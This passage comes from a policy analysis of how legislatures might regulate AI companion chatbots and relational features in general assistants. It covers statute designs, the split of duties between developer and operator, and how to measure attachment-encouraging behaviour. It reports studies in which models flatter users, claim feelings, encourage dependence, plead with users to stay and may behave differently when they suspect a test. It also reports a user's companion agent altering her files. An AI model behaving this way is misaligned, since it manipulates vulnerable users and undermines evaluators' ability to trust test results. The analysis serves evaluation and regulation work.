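Another gap is that the companion provisions don't require age checks. An operator has a defence if it had reason to believe the user was an adult, and a false birth year might provide that reason. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that operators may also have to consider clues from context, so a company that ignored months of talk about tenth-grade homework would have a weaker defence.

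### Duties tied to features

A law could instead attach each duty to a feature, such as memory, personas or unprompted messages. California's default limits on memory and notifications for children work this way, as do some of New York's prohibitions and Senator Markey's proposal to stop chatbots from messaging minors first.

AB 1064's findings explain why legislators worry about features in general-purpose products. According to them, companion features "regularly appear" in chatbots that nobody intended to meet social needs, and make children more likely to become attached. The findings also single out personalisation unrelated to a task the user began. That standard would allow a chatbot to remember a student's algebra mistakes, but not to use a remembered breakup to keep the student talking.

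The source-code study by Feng and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify a companion from its features. All twelve projects they examined handled some form of memory, so a companion law that applied to anything with memory would cover both Miru, a companion character, and Letta Code, a system for coding and other tasks. Feng and colleagues treated Letta Code as a boundary case because its documentation presents it for both companionship and assistance. Its default template for describing the user covers the person's motivations and frustrations, which could be as useful for coding as for companionship.

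The projects differed more in how they used these features. Miru's instructions to its model describe a long absence as a possible sign that the user has grown cold. The assistant Sentient uses such an absence to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions. Miru may also send a greeting because the user has been silent, while the assistant GAIA acts unprompted only for reminders and tasks it is tracking.

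Lawmakers could use these differences to write a narrower test, covering only systems that store guesses about a relationship or contact users for no practical reason. That test would cover fewer coding tools, but companions and assistants overlap. For example, the companion N.E.K.O keeps users' corrections much as a careful assistant would.

Rules based on features work much better when each feature triggers only a duty about that feature, because a companion law that applies in full to any product with one such feature covers too many products. A law could require any product with memory to let users see, correct and delete what it has stored, including its inferences about them. It could also require any product that sends unprompted messages to stop sending them when the user asks. A coding assistant would lose almost nothing under either rule.

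To enforce such duties, a regulator would need to inspect settings and code, because a conversation doesn't reveal how a limit works. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours. GAIA's developers only instruct the model not to repeat offers that the user has declined, and the model could ignore that instruction. Feng and colleagues recommend storing refusals as fixed rules for this reason. A heartbeat add-on for companions also relies on the model, since it sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for staying silent.

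The wording of a deletion right would matter too. When a user deletes a record in Leon, another assistant, the program marks it as deleted but removes it only after a retention period. If a statute required companies to "delete" a memory but set no deadline, a user's confession could stay on a server for months.

Companies could avoid rules based on features by renaming a feature, for example by calling memory "project notes". Defining memory by what the software retains would prevent most of that. It would do little about users who add a persona or memory themselves, but a duty that covers the company's own features can reasonably exclude those additions.

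### Behaviours barred in any chatbot

A behavioural ban applies to every chatbot, so nobody has to decide whether a product is a companion. It might prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human, using guilt to stop users from leaving, or telling users that their friends don't understand them.

The People-First Chatbot Bill covers chatbots this broadly. EPIC and its partners revised the model bill in June 2026, borrowing language from existing laws and proposals, and tried to make it withstand a constitutional challenge. The Consumer Federation of America's (2026) federal version, dated July, regulates any "artificial intelligence chatbot provider" and refers to "harmful design features for minors". Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques is more specific, but it protects only minors and applies only to companions as the act defines them. China's ban on emotional manipulation also protects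 adults, but only on covered services.

Compliance with some of these bans would be fairly easy to check. Investigators could use test accounts to say goodbye to an assistant several hundred times, after different kinds of conversation, and count how often it pleaded with them to stay. They could compare the result with complaints and with the company's own tests. A pattern would be much stronger evidence than one screenshot, which might leave out what the user had asked for.

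Other bans are harder to write. Washington will restrict outputs that encourage minors to withhold information from a "trusted adult", which the Future of Privacy Forum notes the law doesn't define. The Forum also points out that such rules are difficult to apply when a family has conflict or abuse. If a girl says that her father hits her and asks whether to tell him about the chat, the safest answer may be no. A good rule would let the assistant say so while urging her to tell a teacher or another adult she trusts.

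A company could also avoid the prohibited words and still pressure users to stay. Its assistant might stop saying "don't go" and instead end every goodbye with a question about the user's worst problem. Legislators could ban any technique likely to pressure a user into staying, but that would make ordinary follow-up questions riskier and expose the ban to the kind of free-speech challenge that New York's law is vulnerable to.

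This design therefore works best for a short list of behaviours that hardly any user needs. A student doesn't need a homework helper that acts hurt when the student leaves to go to bed. An adult might enjoy a companion that does this, so a legislature would have to decide whether adults could opt in. The rule would fail if companies could turn the behaviour on by default and call it the user's choice.

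### Duties that begin when a conversation becomes personal

Under this design, a coding assistant would be treated as an ordinary tool until a conversation or a pattern of use became relational. The company might then have to suggest breaks, stop the assistant from claiming feelings, or avoid using personal memories to start new conversations.

A true conversation-level rule would apply only when a student began confiding in the assistant every night, not during an algebra lesson. China comes closest by requiring an extra notice when users show signs of dependence. The amended GUARD Act in the US Senate also includes a test of whether a chatbot engages with emotional disclosures, but it uses that behaviour to classify the chatbot and then restricts access to it.

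A regulator would need to know which patterns the company looks for, what it does when it finds one, and how often it misses one. Checking this would require test conversations and probably a sample of real ones. The company would also have to monitor all users' conversations to find the few that matter, which would reduce users' privacy even if only software reads the messages.

The easiest way for a company to avoid rules based on behaviour is to set the threshold for applying them too high. It could also keep no history, so that no pattern appeared, and users could avoid the restrictions by spreading their conversations over several accounts. A threshold set by regulators would help with the first problem, but it would also encourage companies to treat people just above it very differently from people just below.

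Timing is also a problem, because the user may already be attached by the time a pattern is clear. Adults who relied on ChatGPT for support described new safety restrictions as abrupt and cold, and a rule that took effect halfway through a relationship could feel the same. The duties it triggers should therefore be gentle, such as suggesting a break or making it easy to contact a friend. A ban on guilt-tripping or isolating users should apply from the first message regardless.

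### A general duty to assess and reduce risk

Instead of listing behaviours, a legislature can require the operator to find out how its product might hurt people and take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. California's SB 1119 does this for children and also requires independent audits.

Such a duty can be demanding. The bill's June version would have required operators to consider the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, academic research and data from actual use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). That version also proposed annual audits, which the final law made less frequent, and a way for researchers to use anonymised audit data. According to the California State Senate, the final law also requires a mechanism for reporting incidents, which the attorney general oversees.

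For the study assistant, a useful assessment would estimate how many users return mainly to talk about personal matters, test how the assistant responds to them, and record what the company changed as a result. A regulator would compare the assessment with complaints, internal messages and test results. If the company's data showed thousands of users talking to the assistant for hours each night, but the assessment omitted them, the regulator would have a strong case.

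This duty can cover problems that legislators did not anticipate, such as a new voice that makes users far more attached. It also lets the maker of a coding assistant write a shorter assessment than the maker of a girlfriend app. The drawback is that neither company knows exactly how much risk reduction is enough until a regulator or court objects.

A company that wanted to avoid the duty would probably do so through paperwork. It could hire an agreeable auditor or define companionship as a misuse that it needn't assess. The duty should therefore cover uses that the company can reasonably expect, including ones it doesn't advertise. Auditors should also run their own tests, because they can't learn much about how the assistant treats a lonely user by only checking that a document exists.

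### Three products under the five designs

In the table, the companion app sells AI romantic partners that remember users and message them first. The general-purpose assistant has memory but no persona by default. The coding assistant remembers a user's projects and preferences.

| Design | Romantic companion app | General-purpose assistant with memory | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for any system able to sustain a relationship | All duties | All duties | Probably all duties, unless exempt as a narrow tool |
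| Duties tied to features | Rules on memory, personas and unprompted messages | Rules on memory, plus any other listed feature it offers | Rules on memory |
| Behaviours barred in any chatbot | Some characters may need major changes | Some habits may need retraining | Little effect |
| Duties that begin when a conversation becomes personal | Almost from the first message | Only in some conversations | Rarely, but the company must still monitor |
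| General duty to reduce risk | A detailed assessment centred on dependence | A detailed assessment that includes companion-like use | Usually a short assessment |

Every design covers the companion app, so the choice matters mainly for the other two products. The relationship test is worst for the coding assistant, which may face the full set of duties because it has a memory feature that helps someone fix a program. The conversation-level test fits the general-purpose assistant most closely in theory, but it requires the most surveillance.

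Bans on manipulation and duties tied to features avoid both problems, but they wouldn't cover a user's growing dependence on an assistant that broke no specific rule. A general duty to reduce risk could help, and a legislature could limit its audits to products with many users or clear signs of companion use. A revenue threshold like California's is a poor substitute for those criteria, because a small companion app can have very attached users.

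### Dividing the duties between developer and operator

OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, since it trains the models and runs the app. Many smaller companies rent a model from a developer and build their own app on it. If an AI girlfriend on such an app begs a user not to leave, the cause could be the developer's training, the operator's description of the character's personality, or both.

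Connecticut puts the duties for companion chatbots on the operator. It exempts a company that supplies a model or system to someone else, to the extent that the supplier doesn't "solely determine" the use, interface or setting in which people encounter it. This makes sense for a developer whose model runs in thousands of unrelated apps. But the word "solely" could also exempt a developer that helped design a companion app, since it made none of those decisions alone.

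A lawyer might argue that the exemption covers a general-purpose assistant because users choose what to do with it, so the company doesn't solely determine its use. A court would probably reject this argument because the company controls the interface, and the reference to "end users" suggests that the exemption is for suppliers who sell through another business.

The same act handles hiring software better. A developer that sold or configured an automated tool for hiring decisions must give the employer or other business using it all the information that business needs to comply. The developer can also agree by contract to take on some of the duties. The companion provisions contain no equivalent requirement.

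Extending that rule to chatbots would help small operators. A developer is best placed to measure how often its model flatters users, claims to have feelings or loses its safeguards in long conversations. It could give operators those results and warn them before an update that might change the model's behaviour. Operators would remain responsible for the persona, memory settings, notifications, age checks and crisis protocol, which they control. They would also have to test the finished product, since having the model play a possessive character can undo much of its training.

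Trade secret claims could limit what developers share with operators. Connecticut lets the developer of a hiring tool withhold trade secrets if it gives notice and explains why. For chatbots, a legislature could protect the details of training but still require developers to share test results, which are what operators need.

Homemade companions are harder to fit under such rules. Connecticut's act excludes the operator from its definition of a "user". A woman who connects a commercial model to her own memory files and timer may be both the operator and the person using the companion, in which case the act might impose duties on nobody. Requiring her to publish a crisis protocol for her own use would make no sense.

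Safer defaults in the software people use to build their own companions would help more. Feng and colleagues suggest a read-only mode, confirmation before each action, and settings that send no message unless the model gives a clear instruction to send it. One woman they interviewed did not limit her companion to read-only access until it had altered some files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. If read-only access had been the default, she could have loosened it when she was ready.

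## Can relational behaviour be measured well enough to enforce a rule?

Current measurement is good enough to enforce a ban on a few specific behaviours, such as pleading with a user who says goodbye. It can also show whether one assistant encourages attachment more than another. It isn't good enough to identify individual users who have become too dependent and restrict what they can do.

Before an assistant is released, a regulator can test it with a fixed set of conversations, repeat the test, and use it on every other product. After release, someone has to examine real conversations, preferably over weeks or months, because attachment often grows slowly. Those conversations are private, and usually only the company has them.

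### Tests before release

The simplest tests use a single message. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) had language models write 368 messages based on the feelings expressed in posts about emotional bonds with a chatbot on the forum r/ChatGPT. In one, the user tells the chatbot that nobody else truly understands them. The researchers sent the messages to four general-purpose models (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4). Another model, Qwen-3, graded each reply for signs of encouraging companionship, such as flattering the user or claiming to have feelings, and of keeping a boundary, such as directing the user to other people.

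All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Claude was the most likely to resist being seen as a person when users wrote about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they wrote about loneliness or grief. Kaffee and colleagues worry most that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. Yet Claude told one struggling user that it was okay not to be okay, which many people would call kind, so a regulator would have to decide which replies are wrong before counting them.

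A single message also can't show how an assistant responds as a relationship develops. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) studied parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond like the one a viewer may feel with a television presenter. They used conversations of up to 12 turns in which a language model played the user. One simulated user is a computer science student who first asks for help with an exam topic. He then thanks the chatbot for more than its usefulness, speaks of a genuine connection, and finally treats their relationship as one of the most important in his life. In other versions, he attributes feelings to the chatbot, lets it make decisions for him, does all of these things or, as a control, none of them.

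The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight general-purpose models that were free to consumers in April 2026. Automated graders scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). When the simulated user applied every kind of pressure at once, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control conversations. By the twelfth turn, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged above 1.5, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Models from the same company behaved alike whatever their size, so the differences probably come from training, which a company can change.

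These results come from a stress test. The simulated user had instructions to keep escalating even when the model pushed back, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get such replies.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models playing assigned companion characters, much as ChatGPT does when a user gives it a boyfriend's personality. Another model, acting as the user, tried to provoke harmful behaviour. On average, the tested models behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations when they gave one reply and 28.1% when they gave seven. In the seven-reply conversations with harmful behaviour, about five in six of the failures began after the first reply, so a single-message test would have missed them. The higher rate doesn't prove that models get worse as a conversation goes on, because a model that replies seven times has more chances to fail.

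GPT-5.6 Luna was the safest model overall, failing in 3.8% of conversations, but it failed in 27% of the conversations that tested for infidelity, one of the 13 categories of harm. The categories come from research on Replika, and state chatbot laws don't prohibit infidelity by a chatbot. A regulator would therefore need separate scores for the behaviours its statute covers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) matches the statutes more closely because it checks for flattery, emotional expression, encouragement of a relationship and attempts to prolong the conversation.

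None of these tests put a general-purpose assistant and a companion app through the same conversations, so they can't show which behaves better. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), simulated at-risk users held 1,674 conversations with Replika, whose supportive, mirroring replies sometimes reinforced harmful behaviour. Liao and colleagues report that CompanionHarm, another 2026 test set, consists of real Replika conversations that users shared on Reddit. *AICompanionBench* (2026) is also made up of Replika conversations shared there. Researchers use both to test software that detects harm, not to compare chatbots. People also choose which conversations to post, so neither collection shows how often Replika gives harmful replies.

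### Can software grade the replies?

Nobody can read millions of replies, so researchers use language models as graders. *CompanionSafe* used Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed closely with people, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.95 out of a possible 1. But its task was fairly narrow, since it only had to decide whether the model being tested had shown one specified harmful behaviour.

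Singh and colleagues needed finer judgments, and their two AI graders often differed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52% of replies as 0, while GPT-5.2 scored only 9% as 0. The two ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so it is unlikely that the Claude models did well only because another Claude model was grading them. But the two graders' scores led to different conclusions on 10 of the 24 main comparisons, including seven where they differed on the direction of the effect.

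If a law had capped the average score at 1, all eight models would have passed with Claude as the grader. With GPT-5.2 as the grader, the average across all replies was 1.26, so at least one model would have failed. No people graded the replies, so the study can't show which grader was more accurate.

Using more graders helps only a little. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), three models graded replies on INTIMA's categories and gave three different answers in only about 1.6% of cases. But all three models can make the same mistake, so a regulator would also need people to grade a sample.

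### Detection in real conversations

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues describe detectors they built at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours, including claims of emotion, promises of unconditional agreement, and requests that the user stay for the chatbot's sake. The detectors don't measure harm, because the same affectionate sentence could be harmless for one user and bad for another. In the best system, a filter that needs little compute picks out likely cases and a language model checks them. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the system's flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged across the eight behaviours.

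All the detectors were weakest on claims of emotion, which California and New York both restrict in conversations with minors. Many replies fall somewhere between a pleasantry like "I'm happy to help" and a claim of emotion like "I miss you". Role-play also caused errors. When a language model graded old Replika conversations without the filter, it flagged 27% of replies for claiming a physical body, apparently because most of those replies contained stage directions. A regulator enforcing Washington's rule against claiming to be human would have to decide whether such replies break it.

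Akpinar and colleagues also found that the behaviours cluster. In a set of conversations with signs of delusion, a chatbot that had just asked the user to stay for its own sake was about seven times as likely as usual to do something similar in its next reply. This is a good reason to look for repeated behaviour instead of penalising a single sentence.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied users' behaviour in 114 transcripts that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They looked for 14 signs of overreliance, such as letting the AI settle emotional questions. At least one sign appeared in 63% of the transcripts but in only about 10% of users' messages. The researchers found evidence of harm in only 12 transcripts, so a sign of overreliance is not proof of harm.

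In their best configuration, language models detected 12 of the 14 signs well enough to meet the researchers' standard. They missed every instance of the other two, but there were only five instances of users no longer needing to talk to other people and one of a user returning compulsively. Compulsive return is also hard to see in text, and a company could measure it better from login times.

Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the most widespread of the 12 behaviours but also the hardest to detect. Someone who asks a chatbot about its day may be attached to it or just being polite.

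The study gives weaker evidence on how reliance develops, because the typical history among the 63 users whose records had usable dates spanned only a few hours. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, which a company monitoring its own product couldn't do as easily.

### What detection errors mean for users

Like conversations about suicide, relational conversations are probably rare enough that most of a detector's flags would be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of a million conversations are relational, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of both relational and ordinary conversations. It would flag 4,750 of the 5,000 relational conversations, but also 49,750 of the 995,000 ordinary ones. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

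The real rate may be even lower. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags would be correct.

Published tests can make a detector look more reliable than it would be in use when the sign it looks for is more common in the test messages. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one message in five showed the sign. The best detector for emotional dependence had an F1 score of 0.78, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found. In the full set of users' messages, emotional dependence appeared in only about 1.4%. At that rate, if both shares were 78% in the tests, only about one flag in six would be right. The true figure may be better, because the researchers deliberately made half of the test messages without the sign difficult to classify.

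A company could wait to act until the detector had flagged two separate conversations with the same user. If the million cases were users and the detector's errors were independent, nearly two-thirds of the users the company acted on would be genuine cases. But the errors wouldn't be independent, since a novelist who writes love scenes with an assistant would set off the detector repeatedly.

Checking the flags would add to the loss of privacy that monitoring already causes. In the first example, staff would read about ten ordinary private conversations for every relational one. Akpinar and colleagues recommend analysing only the chatbot's replies and avoiding routine human review. That helps, but replies often reveal what the user wrote, as in "I'm sorry about your divorce."

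If the assistant only suggested a break, most of the 49,750 wrongly flagged users would ignore it, but locking their accounts or contacting a relative would be a serious intrusion. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone shouldn't justify high-stakes action. They also point out that a wrong intervention can disrupt a relationship the user finds supportive.

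The same detector is more useful for estimating overall rates. In the first example, it would flag 5.45% of conversations. A company that knew the detector's error rates could calculate the true rate of 0.5% from that figure, without deciding whether any particular flag was right. But small errors in those error rates can change the estimate a lot. If the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of ordinary conversations instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of about 1%, twice as high.

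### Why a good result may not last

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which report a model's test results. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 and published results for difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance. The updated model gave the kind of answer OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

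This is useful evidence that a developer can change the behaviour quickly. But OpenAI chose the conversations, decided what counted as a good answer and did the grading, so the 97% isn't comparable with another company's score. Even the clinicians who rated the model's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The jump from 50% to 97% between two versions that were both called GPT-5 also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. Updates can make behaviour worse too, as happened in April 2025 when one made GPT-4o more flattering. A certificate for "GPT-5" would therefore mean little unless it named the exact version and the company repeated the test after each significant update.

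Short tests may also miss changes that take more than a dozen turns to appear, and real relationships last for months. In one preliminary run of 36 turns by Singh and colleagues, a Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved" and supporting the user's choice to live entirely for the model. A single run can't show how common this is.

A model may also behave better when it detects a test, and model outputs in alignment evaluations sometimes express suspicion of a test. That suspicion doesn't necessarily change behaviour, and Singh and colleagues saw no sign of it in their eight models. Still, regulators should compare test results with consented samples of real conversations.

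### Duties that measurement can support

The evidence best supports enforcing bans on specific behaviours, if the regulator uses test conversations. It could test how an assistant responds to goodbyes, or to a sincere question about whether it is human, and have people read every flagged reply. That would remove most false alarms without exposing anyone's private chats. A ban on claiming emotions would need much clearer wording, because detectors are unreliable at identifying such claims.

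Relational behaviour can also be measured well enough to require companies to run a common test and publish the results for each version of an assistant. Automated graders agree much more on rankings than on absolute scores, so a regulator could use the results to decide which assistants to investigate, but it shouldn't fine a company just for exceeding a numerical limit.

A regulator could require companies to test crisis protocols in longer conversations that clinicians design and run. Mpathic's mPACT test works this way and includes explicit and subtle signs of risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Leading AI laboratories pay Mpathic, a for-profit company, for advice, so a regulator would want an independent body to run the test.

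Companies could also report trends in real conversations, as long as they published their detectors' error rates and had people check the detectors' results on conversations whose users had consented. Current detectors are accurate enough to trigger a duty when a conversation becomes personal only if the required response is mild, such as suggesting a break. A law that required companies to identify dependent users and cut off their access would cut off many people whom the detectors had wrongly flagged.
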